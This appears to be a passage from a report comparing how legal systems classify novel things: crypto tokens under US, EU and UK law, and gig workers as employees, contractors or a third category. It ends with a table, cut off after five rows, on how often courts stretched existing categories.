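The crypto industry's main complaint during these years was "regulation by enforcement". It accused the SEC of suing companies for breaking rules that it had never properly explained. The law firm Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) agrees that the SEC expressed its views mainly through enforcement actions.

Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, petitioned the SEC for new rules in July 2022. On the same day, the SEC brought an insider-trading case alleging that nine tokens traded on Coinbase were securities, but it did not sue the companies that had issued them. Caroline Pham, a CFTC commissioner, called the case a striking example of regulation by enforcement. SEC staff had published a guide to the *Howey* test in 2019, but Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, counted 38 considerations in it.

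SEC officials also gave different impressions of whether ether, the second-largest token, was a security. William Hinman, a senior official, said in 2018 that sales of ether were no longer securities transactions, because its network had become decentralised. In April 2023 the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, declined to tell a congressional committee whether ether was a security. The CFTC had called it a commodity in a lawsuit a few weeks earlier.

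Gensler replied to the complaint that companies had heard the message and did not like it. He pointed out in 2022 that the SEC had been applying *Howey* to tokens since its report on The DAO, and he considered the vast majority of almost 10,000 tokens securities. The SEC also had a good record in court. Judges ruled for it against the messaging companies Telegram and Kik in 2020 and against LBRY, a video-sharing company, in 2022. Ripple argued that it had not received fair notice of the law, but Torres rejected this defence for the sales to institutions.

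The SEC was largely right about companies that sold tokens to raise money. A company that collects millions of dollars from investors and promises to make their purchase more valuable closely resembles Howey's business, and a competent lawyer could have warned it that its tokens might be securities.

The industry had a stronger case about trading on exchanges. After Torres and Rakoff disagreed, a third Manhattan judge sided with Rakoff in the SEC's case against Coinbase. A judge in Washington then dismissed the SEC's claim that resales of a token issued by the exchange Binance were securities transactions. Because federal judges read *Howey* differently, Coinbase could not have determined from *Howey* alone whether trades on its exchange were securities transactions. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained why it refused to write the rules Coinbase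 had requested, but the court did not order the agency to write any.

The SEC's new leaders dropped the cases against Coinbase and Binance later that year. Its current chairman, Paul Atkins, has described the earlier policy as trying to fit a "square peg in a round hole" (Reed Smith, *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”*). The SEC's announcement of its new approach referred to "more than a decade of uncertainty" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets*). Both statements come from officials who opposed the old policy, so they are weaker evidence than the disagreement among judges.

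### Europe's three classes and Britain's third kind of property

The European Union wrote new categories for tokens, as it had for GMOs. It had a stronger reason to do so than the United States, because European securities law has no close equivalent of the open-ended US category of "investment contract". A token that gave its holder no claim on anyone therefore usually fell outside European securities law.

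The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and the EU adopted it in May 2023. The rules on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, have applied since June 2024 and the rest since December 2024. MiCA does not cover tokens that already count as financial instruments, such as shares recorded on a blockchain. It also leaves out tokens that are unique, such as most digital art. It puts the others into three classes:

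- An *e-money token* aims to keep the value of one official currency, such as the euro. Only a bank or a licensed electronic money institution may issue it, and holders can exchange it for the full amount at any time.
- An *asset-referenced token* aims to keep a steady value by reference to something else, such as gold or several currencies. Its issuer generally needs authorisation and must hold a reserve of assets.
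- The last class contains every other token that MiCA covers, including bitcoin. Anyone offering such a token to the public usually has to publish a "white paper" describing it and its risks, but does not need a regulator's approval for the document.

Exchanges and other crypto service providers need a licence, which they can use throughout the EU. A European company in Ripple's position would know roughly what to publish without predicting how a judge would apply *Howey*. It would still have to show that its token is not a financial instrument. Member states define that term slightly differently in national law, so two countries can classify the same token differently. The EU's securities regulator issued guidelines in December 2024 to reduce such differences.

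British lawmakers addressed the more basic question of whether anyone can own a token. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A "thing in possession" is a physical object, such as a car, and a "thing in action" is a right that its owner can enforce only by going to court, such as a debt. In 1885 a judge said there was no third kind. Bitcoin fits neither definition, because it is not physical and nobody owes its holder anything.

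Judges began treating tokens as property anyway. In 2019, an insurer that had paid hackers a ransom in bitcoin went to the High Court in London to recover it. The court accepted that bitcoin could be property and froze the part of the ransom that investigators had traced to an exchange. Parliament confirmed this approach in the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law on 2 December 2025. Its one substantive section provides that a thing may be property even if it belongs to neither traditional kind. Parliament left judges to define this third kind of property, and to decide which tokens belong to it, case by case.

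### An American statute for stablecoins

Congress first created a legal category for tokens in the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The Act covers *payment stablecoins*, tokens used for payments that the issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Only approved issuers, such as subsidiaries of insured banks, may issue them in the United States. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash or other safe assets for each dollar of stablecoins, and may not pay interest to holders merely for keeping the coins.

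A payment stablecoin from an approved issuer is neither a security nor a commodity under federal law. Congress thus took these tokens out of the dispute between the SEC and the CFTC and put them mainly under banking regulators. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after the regulators issue their final rules if that comes sooner. Stablecoins outside the new category can still be securities, depending on how they work, as the TerraUSD ruling shows.

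### Five classes under the old test

On 17 March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation that sorts tokens into five classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Tokens whose value comes from the operation of a working crypto network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | Art, game items and tokens based on jokes or trends | CryptoPunks | No |
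| Digital tool | Tickets, memberships and other tokens with a practical use | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | Tokens designed to keep a steady value | Dollar-backed payment tokens | Sometimes |
| Digital security | Shares, bonds and other securities recorded on a blockchain | A company's tokenised shares | Yes |

The SEC acknowledges that some tokens may fit more than one class and others none. The table also doesn't fully answer the question, because a company can sell a token from one of the first three classes as part of an investment contract, as Howey did with land. Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that the law classifies the transaction, and that the outcome depends on the issuer's promises, not the token's technology.

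Suppose a company sells tokens to pay for a new network and publishes a budget, a timetable and an explanation of how its work will make the tokens valuable. Under the interpretation, it is selling securities. Once it finishes the network and announces that it has kept its promises, people can trade the tokens without following securities law. The same is true if the company runs out of money and publicly abandons the project. Investors can still sue the company for failing to register the original sale or for misleading them.

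The SEC's position on exchange trading differed from both Torres's and Rakoff's. A later buyer is covered if they would reasonably expect the issuer's promises to still be attached to the token. Someone who bought XRP on an exchange because of Ripple's promises could in principle have met this test, whereas Torres's reasoning made it very difficult for such a buyer to be covered. But the promises must come from the issuer or someone acting for it, so other holders' enthusiasm does not count.

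One part of the SEC's interpretation gives issuers a reason to say little about their plans. The SEC thinks vague promises, without a timetable or funding, probably do not create an investment contract, yet it also encourages issuers to describe their plans in detail. An issuer who follows that advice is more likely to be selling a security than one who makes only vague promises, although the second issuer's customers probably need more protection.

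The interpretation lists LBRY's token as a digital commodity. This does not strictly contradict the SEC's 2022 court victory over LBRY, because the judge had ruled on how the company sold the token. LBRY had already announced in 2023 that it was closing, largely because of debts to its lawyers and the SEC.

Baker Botts' *SEC and CFTC Issue Interpretive Guidance Establishing Crypto Asset Classification Framework* points out that the CFTC did not issue the interpretation jointly, but the agency promised to apply its own statute consistently with it. This ended the open disagreement between the agencies without giving the CFTC new powers. When the SEC accepts that a token is a commodity, oversight of ordinary trading in it moves to the CFTC, which can generally punish fraud but cannot license the exchange.

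Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) warns that the interpretation does not bind courts or resolve how state securities laws apply. Now that the *Chevron* doctrine has been overturned, a judge who reads *Howey* differently has even less reason to defer to the SEC.

The SEC proposed more durable rules, called Regulation Crypto Assets, on 18 August 2026. A new project could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering the sale, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). A second exemption would allow up to $75 million a year. The SEC would also override state registration requirements for these sales. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) describes a safe harbour in which a token would no longer be subject to an investment contract once its issuer filed a form certifying that it had completed, or permanently stopped, the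 work it promised.

The form would give traders a date on which a token's status changed, which the March interpretation often cannot do. But Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, notes that the rules would leave "investment contract" undefined, so the *Howey* test would still determine which sales needed an exemption. The proposed rules have no legal effect until the SEC adopts a final version.

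### The proposed handover from the SEC to the CFTC

Only Congress can give the CFTC power over ordinary token trading. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act would do so by creating a class of "digital commodities". The House passed it on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. The House version defines a digital commodity as a token that is intrinsically linked to a blockchain and takes its value from people's use of that blockchain. It excludes shares, other ordinary securities and payment stablecoins.

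The *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* would regulate such a token differently as its network developed. While a company was raising money to build the network, it would sell tokens under an SEC exemption and publish information about its finances, plans and insiders. It could later certify that the network was a "mature blockchain system", which broadly means that no person or group controls it. The certification would take effect after 60 days unless the SEC challenged it. Most of the SEC's requirements would then end, and the CFTC would be the main regulator. Exchanges, brokers and dealers handling digital commodities would also have to register with the CFTC in new categories.

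Control is a sensible test for the handover. If one company still runs a network, investors need to know what it is doing, and it can tell them. Once nobody is in charge, there may be no one able to write the disclosures. But control can be informal. A founder may own few tokens and have no special vote, yet most developers may still follow their lead. The bill would also give companies a reason to spread out formal control before giving up real influence.

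The Senate put off a vote on the bill until September 2026. On 15 September a procedural motion to advance it failed by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed, with all the Democrats and four Republicans against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). By then the text was more than 600 pages long.

NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a dispute over which agency should regulate crypto. The bill would have given most of the authority to the CFTC, which is far smaller than the SEC. Critics believed the industry preferred the CFTC because of its size, which industry executives denied. Both sides agree that someone should supervise token exchanges. The critics' concern is fair, because a well-defined legal category will not protect anyone if the regulator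 lacks the staff to enforce it. Congress could address this by giving the CFTC more money or the SEC more of the work.

The CLARITY Act had still not passed in mid-November, according to *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026), although Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its sponsors, said that it now closed a loophole Democrats had complained about. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. An industry study considered passage by then possible but unlikely, according to *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026). Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of the crypto industry, is expected to lead the Senate Banking Committee. According to the newsletter *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*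 (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), the bill is dead in its current form.

Its failure matters even though the SEC already treats most well-known tokens as commodities, because a later chairman could withdraw the March interpretation about as easily as Atkins issued it. In a statement quoted by Charltons Quantum, Atkins has argued that the industry needs legislation to stop a "future rogue regulator" from undoing his work. His opponents could describe him in similar terms, so both sides have good reason to want the line in a statute.

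### What people can still sue over

The new categories have settled the easier cases. An approved payment stablecoin will have its own American rules, and a company selling an ordinary token in Europe knows which regulation to read. Nobody now seriously argues that bitcoin is a security. A tokenised share clearly is one, but classifying it does not determine how companies should handle it. Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the SEC's August proposal does not cover how companies should store or trade tokens that are securities. In early December Atkins said SEC staff should move towards formal rules on tokenised securities, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026).

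The dispute between Torres and Rakoff remains open. Lawyers now call it the problem of the "traveling investment contract", one that follows a token from buyer to buyer. Mondaq's *SEC Clarifies the Application of Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* lists it among the questions that the March interpretation did not resolve. The SEC can decide not to bring such cases, but it cannot stop private investors from suing, as Andrew Samuels did over his Lido tokens. States can also sue under their own securities laws. Oregon sued Coinbase in April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its case against the company.

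## Are gig workers employees, contractors or a third kind of worker?

American and British courts distinguished employees from independent contractors long before Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 and Lyft followed in 2012. The distinction first mattered in accident cases, because judges thought it fair to hold employers responsible for workers' actions only if they controlled how the work was done. Legislatures later used much the same distinction to decide whom employment law would protect. The apps made workers harder to classify by letting them choose their own hours while closely supervising their work.

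In *Cotter v. Lyft, Inc* (2015), Judge Chhabria, who later heard the salmon and Lido cases, considered whether Lyft's drivers were employees under California law. The most valuable protection at stake for the drivers was a rule requiring employers to reimburse work expenses. If the drivers were employees, Lyft owed them for fuel and wear on their cars, a claim their lawyers eventually valued at $126 million.

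### One driver, two tests

Under the *control test*, a worker is an employee if the company has the right to control how they do the work. California's version comes from a 1989 case about cucumber pickers. It adds secondary questions, such as who supplies the equipment, how much skill the work takes, and whether the work is part of the company's regular business. A judge or jury weighs all the answers together.

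Suppose a woman drives for Lyft in her own car. She works when she likes, ignores requests she doesn't want and often has Uber's app open too. This suggests she is in business for herself. But Lyft sets the fare, has told drivers to greet passengers with a fist bump, and can remove her from the app if passengers rate her badly. Driving takes no special skill, and Lyft would have no rides to sell without drivers. According to a summary on LexBlog, the judges in the first Uber and Lyft cases weighed facts like these and concluded that a reasonable jury could decide either way.

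The *ABC test* starts by presuming that she is an employee. To rebut this, the company must prove all of the following:

- A: she is free from its control, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: her work is outside the usual course of its business.
- C: she customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Lyft could make a respectable argument that a driver meets part A of the ABC test, freedom from the company's control, because she chooses her own hours. It would almost certainly fail part B, which requires her work to be outside the company's usual business, because Lyft sells rides. It would probably also fail part C, which requires her to have an independent business of the same kind, unless she ran something like her own limousine service. Failing any one part makes her an employee under this test, so she would almost certainly be one.

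Under California's earlier control test, once a worker showed that they had worked for a company, the company already had to prove that the worker was not its employee. The ABC test is much harder for companies to satisfy, mainly because they must meet each of its three conditions, however strong their case is on the others.

### California changes its mind

At a hearing in January 2015, Chhabria called the state's test "woefully outdated" and said Lyft drivers "seem to fall into a third category" (Barnes & Thornburg, *Lyft Is Facing the Ride of Its Life*), but he had no power to create one. In his written ruling that March, he said the jury would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes", and suggested the legislature might want to step in. On the same day, Judge Edward Chen of the same court sent a similar case against Uber to a jury (*Order Denying Defendant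 Uber Technologies, Inc.'s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2015).

Lyft and Uber both settled before a jury heard the evidence, and both kept treating their drivers as contractors. Lyft first offered its drivers $12.25 million, which Judge Chhabria rejected as too little, and then settled for $27 million. Uber settled for $20 million in 2019, after an appeals court ruled that most of its drivers had to arbitrate their claims individually.

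The California Supreme Court adopted the ABC test in *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about a courier firm that had reclassified its drivers from employees to contractors in 2004. The state's wage rules define employing someone to include allowing them to work, and the court thought the old test was too narrow for that broad definition. Under part B of the new test, a worker can be a contractor only if the work is outside the hiring company's usual business. The court gave the example that a shop does not employ a plumber it calls in to fix a leak, but a clothing maker does employ seamstresses who sew at home from cloth and patterns it supplies.

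*Dynamex* covered only those wage rules. In September 2019, the legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which extended the ABC test to most of the state's employment law from January 2020. The test also threatened many people who had little in common with couriers, so lawmakers exempted doctors, lawyers, estate agents and dozens of other occupations. AB5 at first exempted freelance writers only if they sent a publication no more than 35 pieces a year. Writers complained that they were losing work, and the legislature removed the limit within a year. It has continued to adjust the exemptions, and the latest changes took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

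Uber responded by changing some of the working conditions on which its drivers' classification depended. It began showing Californian drivers where a trip was going before they accepted it, and let them set their own prices as a multiple of its standard fare. The state sued Uber and Lyft anyway. In August 2020 a judge ordered both companies to treat drivers as employees, rejecting the argument that they were technology companies rather than transport companies.

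That order never took effect, because in November 2020 voters passed Proposition 22, a ballot measure sponsored by the companies. It made app-based drivers independent contractors, provided the company does not dictate their hours, make them accept particular jobs or stop them working for rivals. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and won 58.6 percent of the vote. The next year, Uber stopped letting drivers set prices.

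Proposition 22 gave drivers some of what employees get. They receive at least 120 percent of the minimum wage for *engaged time*, which runs from accepting a job to finishing it, plus an allowance for each mile. They also get accident insurance and, if they drive enough hours, money towards health cover. They get no pay for time spent waiting for jobs and no unemployment insurance. So although the measure, which the companies wrote, calls drivers contractors, it in effect puts them in an intermediate category. The legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote in each house.

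Hector Castellanos, a driver, and a trade union challenged Proposition 22. The state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over compensation for workplace injuries, and they argued that voters could not limit that power by an ordinary ballot measure. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024). It held that voters share the legislature's power to make law on this subject, and did not consider whether drivers resemble employees. In 2025 the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions and bargain collectively while remaining contractors.

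### The federal rule keeps changing

Federal minimum wage law has its own test, based on whether a worker depends economically on the company or is in business for themselves. The US Department of Labor issued its first formal rule on the subject in January 2021, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls what followed a "regulatory seesaw". The Biden administration withdrew the rule, but a Texas court restored it. The department replaced it with a new rule in 2024, then told its staff in May 2025, under President Trump, to stop applying the new rule.

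The US Department of Labor's latest rule on classifying workers as employees or independent contractors came out on 19 November 2026. It has five factors, two of which are "core": how much control the company has over the work, and whether the worker can make a profit or loss (Randall, 2026, *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*). If both core factors indicate the same classification, it is probably the right one. The 2024 rule had six factors and did not rank them. When the department published that rule, it criticised the 2021 version for narrowing the facts that counted under several factors (Federal Register, 2024, *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act*).

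For the Lyft driver, giving priority to the core factors probably helps the company. She controls her hours and can earn more by choosing when and where to drive, although she cannot set the price. The strongest reason to treat her as an employee is that Lyft's business consists of rides, but this now counts for less. When the department proposed the rule in February, Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Expand Gig Worker Status Rules* (2026) also predicted that it would make it easier for gig companies to establish contractor status.

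The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. It does not change tax law or override state law, according to the US Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026). A Californian lorry driver could therefore be a contractor under federal minimum wage law and an employee under the state's. The rule may also matter less than its predecessors. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Agency’s Gig Worker Flip-Flopping Weakens Rules in Court* notes that courts no longer defer to agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine, and that most federal appeals courts already have their own versions of the test. The department will also find it harder to persuade those courts because it has changed its position so often.

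### Britain's third status

When Uber arrived in London in 2012, British law already had a status between employee and contractor, called *worker*. A worker in this sense agrees to do work personally for another party that is not simply a customer of their business. These workers get the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not redundancy pay or protection against unfair dismissal.

Two Uber drivers in London, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed that they were workers. In its contracts, Uber described itself as an agent that put passengers in touch with self-employed drivers. An employment tribunal ruled for the drivers in October 2016, and called it "faintly ridiculous" to think of Uber in London as 30,000 small businesses sharing a platform. Uber lost all three of its appeals.

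The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Uber's final appeal in *Uber BV v. Aslam* (2021). Lord Leggatt wrote that judges should not start from the written contract, because Parliament had passed employment laws to protect people who have little say over their contracts. He looked instead at how the work was organised. Uber set the fares and the contract terms. It logged drivers out for a while if they refused too many trips, used ratings to decide who could keep driving, and stopped drivers and passengers from making their own arrangements. The court also agreed with the tribunal that drivers were working whenever they had the app on, were in the area where they were licensed and were willing to take trips.

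Uber then announced that it would treat more than 70,000 British drivers as workers. But it paid the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepted a trip, so pay for waiting time remained in dispute.

Deliveroo's riders lost in the same court two years later, in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v. Central Arbitration Committee* (2023). Their union wanted Deliveroo to bargain with it over riders in part of north London. Deliveroo's contract let riders send someone else to make a delivery without asking permission. The Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition, had found in 2017 that this right was genuine, although few riders used it. The Supreme Court held that such a broad right was inconsistent with an employment relationship. Riders could also turn down orders and work for competitors, but the right to send a substitute was the main reason they lost.

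The right to send a substitute matters because both employees and workers have to promise to do the work themselves. Someone who may hand the job to anybody else has promised only that it will get done, which is what a business promises. Uber could not easily have given its drivers the same right, because London licenses each driver individually and passengers expect the driver whose picture they saw in the app.

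The distinction is logical but a poor guide to who needs protection. A Deliveroo rider who never sends a substitute works much like one who has no right to. Deliveroo had rewritten the substitution clause shortly before the 2017 hearing. A company that doesn't mind who delivers the food can keep all its riders out of the category by giving them a right to send substitutes, even if most will never use it.

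### The case for an "independent worker"

In 2015, the former acting US labour secretary Seth Harris and the economist Alan Krueger proposed a new category of US worker in *A Proposal for Modernizing Labor Laws for Twenty-First-Century Work*. These "independent workers" would find customers through an intermediary such as Uber and choose when to work. They could bargain collectively, would be protected from discrimination, and could get insurance and other benefits through the intermediary, which would pay half their payroll taxes. They would not get a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance.

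Harris and Krueger left the minimum wage out of their proposal because they thought nobody could say which company, if any, a driver was working for between trips. A driver with the Uber and Lyft apps both open might be waiting for a trip from either company or doing the shopping. Ross Eisenbrey and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, replied that Uber records exactly when drivers are logged in. Krueger had used such records himself to calculate drivers' hourly earnings in a study he wrote with an Uber economist.

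That reply shows that companies can measure waiting time, but not how two companies should share its cost. In 2018, New York City's taxi regulator addressed this by setting a minimum payment for each trip, increased to account for the share of time drivers typically spend without a passenger. Each company therefore pays for waiting in proportion to the trips it sells. The city did this without reclassifying anyone, which undermines the claims that these workers cannot have a minimum wage and that they must be employees to get one.

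A more serious objection is that employers would move existing employees into the cheaper category. Miriam Cherry and Antonio Aloisi's *"Dependent Contractors" in the Gig Economy* (2017) looks for evidence of this by comparing Canada, Italy and Spain. The table adds Britain and Australia.

| Country | Category | Who belongs in it | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | "Parasubordinate" collaborator | People who do continuing, mainly personal work in coordination with a client | Labour court procedure from 1973, a pension scheme from the mid-1990s |
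| Spain | Economically dependent self-employed worker, from 2007 | People who earn at least 75 percent of their income from one client | Annual leave, compensation if the client ends the contract without good reason |
| Canada | Dependent contractor, from the 1970s | Contractors who depend on a company much as employees do | Collective bargaining, reasonable notice of termination |
| United Kingdom | Worker | People who must do the work themselves for someone who is not just a customer | Minimum wage, paid holiday |
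| Australia | Employee-like worker, from 2024 | Platform contractors with features such as low pay or weak bargaining power | Minimum standards, protection from unfair removal from an app |

Italy is the best evidence for the objection. Pension contributions for collaborators began in 1996 at 10 percent of pay, compared with about a third for employees, and businesses could end a collaborator's contract far more easily. The category was meant to help people who were not employees, but many companies started using it for what were really ordinary office jobs. A 2003 reform tried to stop this by requiring each contract to name a specific project, but employers often gave vague descriptions. In 2015 Italy abolished project contracts and extended employment law to collaborators whose work the client organises. Its highest court applied that rule in 2020 to riders for Foodora, a food delivery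 company.

In Spain, the problem was instead that few workers registered for the category. They had to tell their client that they depended on it and show where their income came from. A decade after the law passed, only about 10,000 had registered, a small fraction of those who probably qualified. The delivery company Glovo did use the category for riders, but in 2020 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that one of these riders had been an employee all along.

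Cherry and Aloisi think Canada's "dependent contractor" category has worked best. Ontario's labour relations statute includes dependent contractors in its definition of "employee", so a company cannot avoid collective bargaining by reclassifying employees as dependent contractors. In February 2020, the province's labour board ruled that Foodora couriers in Toronto and Mississauga were dependent contractors and could unionise. Almost 90 percent of those who voted chose the union, but Foodora had left Canada before anyone counted the ballots.

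Whether employers move employees into a middle category seems to depend mostly on how much money it saves them and how easily they can get around the legal boundary. Italy made the middle category much cheaper and policed it weakly, whereas Ontario gave its dependent contractors the same bargaining rights as employees. Britain falls somewhere in between. Uber's drivers moved up from contractor to worker status, but it is much harder to count the workers who would otherwise have been employees. Britain also shows a problem that Harris and Krueger underestimated. They hoped a third category would reduce litigation, but it creates a second boundary to litigate, as Uber and Deliveroo both did.

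The Harris and Krueger proposal looks riskier than Ontario's model because an employer could use it to avoid paying the minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. Harris and Krueger tried to limit the category to people who choose their own hours and work through an intermediary, which would exclude most office and factory jobs. But a determined company could get around this limit by reorganising shift work as optional tasks on an app.

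Australia's 2024 law tries to avoid this by excluding anyone who already counts as an employee and by having a tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, set the standards. The Commission can set minimum pay for employee-like workers, but not overtime rates. In November 2025 Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed with the transport workers' union to ask the Commission for minimum pay of at least A$31.30 an hour. If minimum rates stay close to what employees earn, companies will have little reason to prefer the new category.

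### Making the platform prove it

The European Union kept the existing categories but changed the burden of proof. Under its Platform Work Directive, if the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves that they are genuinely self-employed. The presumption is useful because the platform holds most of the evidence, including the software settings that determine who is offered which job. A rider who had to prove employment might not know why the app had stopped sending them orders.

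The European Commission estimated in 2021 that platforms were wrongly treating up to 5.5 million people as self-employed. Its original proposal listed five signs of control, such as setting pay or restricting working hours, and any two of them would have triggered a presumption of employment throughout the EU. Governments could not agree on the list. The final text lets each country decide what counts as control under its own law and practice, so the same rider might be presumed an employee in one country but not in another. Countries also do not have to apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security cases. No government voted against this version in October 2024, and only Germany abstained, according to *Zero for 27* (2026) on the blog Thoughts of European.

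Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as three of them. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is among the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About half of the others were debating bills. Trade unions told Stawiska's outlet, EUobserver, that some countries were planning to weaken their existing protections.

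Germany had no draft law a month before the deadline. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) argue that the main problem in the country's food delivery trade is subcontracting. A small intermediary may employ the riders on paper while the platform still decides what they do. Presuming that riders are employees does not help much if the dispute is over which company employs them. The upper house of Germany's parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, which Bronowicka and Kocher support.

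The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that writes labour treaties, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. Article 9 requires countries to classify platform workers correctly, "guided mainly by the facts" of the work and the pay. The negotiators considered a presumption of employment but left it out, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms.

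In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) reads Article 9 as still allowing countries to adopt their own presumptions. De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations, so employers may well read the article differently. The convention's scope is clearer, since it covers platform workers "regardless of their classification of status in employment". Many of its protections apply to contractors too. For example, a self-employed rider would have the right to stop delivering in a dangerous storm without the platform punishing them. Governments may adapt some protections to a worker's status, so the label still matters, but less than it does in California. The convention binds only countries that ratify it.

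### Effects on pay and jobs

Companies often warn that classifying gig workers as employees would destroy jobs and flexibility, while unions argue that contractor status keeps pay low. Laws from the past few years offer some evidence on both claims, but it is weaker than either side suggests.

The best-known study of AB5 comes from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Liya Palagashvili and colleagues (2024) used a national household survey to compare Californian occupations covered by the law with the same occupations in other states, before and after it took effect. They found that self-employment in the covered occupations fell by 10.5 percent and total employment by 4.4 percent, with no robust evidence that ordinary jobs increased to compensate. If AB5 had simply turned contractors into employees, total employment should have stayed about the same.

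But the pandemic reached California less than three months after the law took effect. Comparing states removes the pandemic's effect only if it hit the same occupations equally hard everywhere, and California closed its performance venues and salons for longer than many other states did. The study also provides little evidence about Uber drivers, because Uber did not reclassify them during 2020 and Proposition 22 then exempted them from the law.

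Research on Proposition 22 has mostly looked at pay. Before the vote, Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that its pay guarantee would be worth only $5.64 an hour. They subtracted unpaid waiting time, driving costs above the mileage allowance, and the payroll taxes and benefits an employer would have covered. A 2022 study by the research group PolicyLink and Rideshare Drivers United, which campaigns for drivers, tracked 55 Californian drivers through an app and put their net pay at $6.20 an hour. In 2024, Jacobs, Reich and colleagues analyzed records from more than 1,000 drivers in five American cities and found that typical net pay before tips was well below the local minimum wage, including in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

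The 2024 study is much stronger than the one with 55 volunteers, who may have joined because they were unhappy with their pay. Company figures are usually far higher because they leave out waiting time and costs. Some of the gap comes from real disagreement about how to count these, since a driver may be waiting for two companies at once and might have owned a car anyway. None of these studies compares pay before and after the vote, so they show that drivers earned little under Proposition 22, but not that it reduced their pay.

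Drivers also benefit from flexible hours. M. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Uber, used the hours and earnings of nearly 200,000 drivers to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at different times of the week. They calculated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from a less flexible one. Employment law does not require fixed shifts, so a company could employ drivers and still let them choose their hours. But once it had to pay them a minimum wage for waiting, it would have a reason to limit how many could log in when demand was low.

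Spain's Rider Law of 2021 presumes that people who deliver for platforms are employees. Spain should therefore be the clearest test of employee status, but figures on its riders from the law's first four years mostly describe a market in which Glovo, one of the largest companies, was not following the law. Glovo kept using self-employed riders, and in 2022 labour inspectors fined it €79 million over some 10,600 riders it should have employed. It announced in December 2024 that it would switch to employment contracts, and did so during 2025. Deliveroo left Spain in November 2021, and nearly 4,000 people lost their jobs. The law was probably not the only cause, because Deliveroo had a small share of the Spanish market and said that staying would take more investment than it could justify.

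## How often were old categories stretched, and how long did it take?

Courts and agencies started with an existing category in eleven of the twelve disputes in the table below, and in eight of the twelve, what they were classifying is still in an old category today. The numbers in brackets are years since first use. A decision counts as binding if the parties had to obey it or, for LLCs, if taxpayers could rely on it. A rule counts as lasting if it has applied without a break for at least five years and no enacted law is due to replace it.

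| Dispute | First use | First official position | First binding decision | Lasting rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations as citizens in US federal courts | 1789 | 1809 (20) | 1809 (20) | 1958 (169) | Stretching, then a statute that revised the rule |
| Corporations as "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment | 1868 | 1886 (18) | 1888 (20) | 1888 (20) | Stretching |
| US taxation of LLCs | 1977 | 1980 (3) | 1988 (11) | 1997 (20) | Stretching, then a choice between old categories |
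| Unregistered DAOs in US law | 2016 | 2022 (6) | 2023 (7) | Open | Stretching |
| Engineered crops as plant pests in the US | 1983 | 1986 (3) | 1987 (4) | Open | Stretching |
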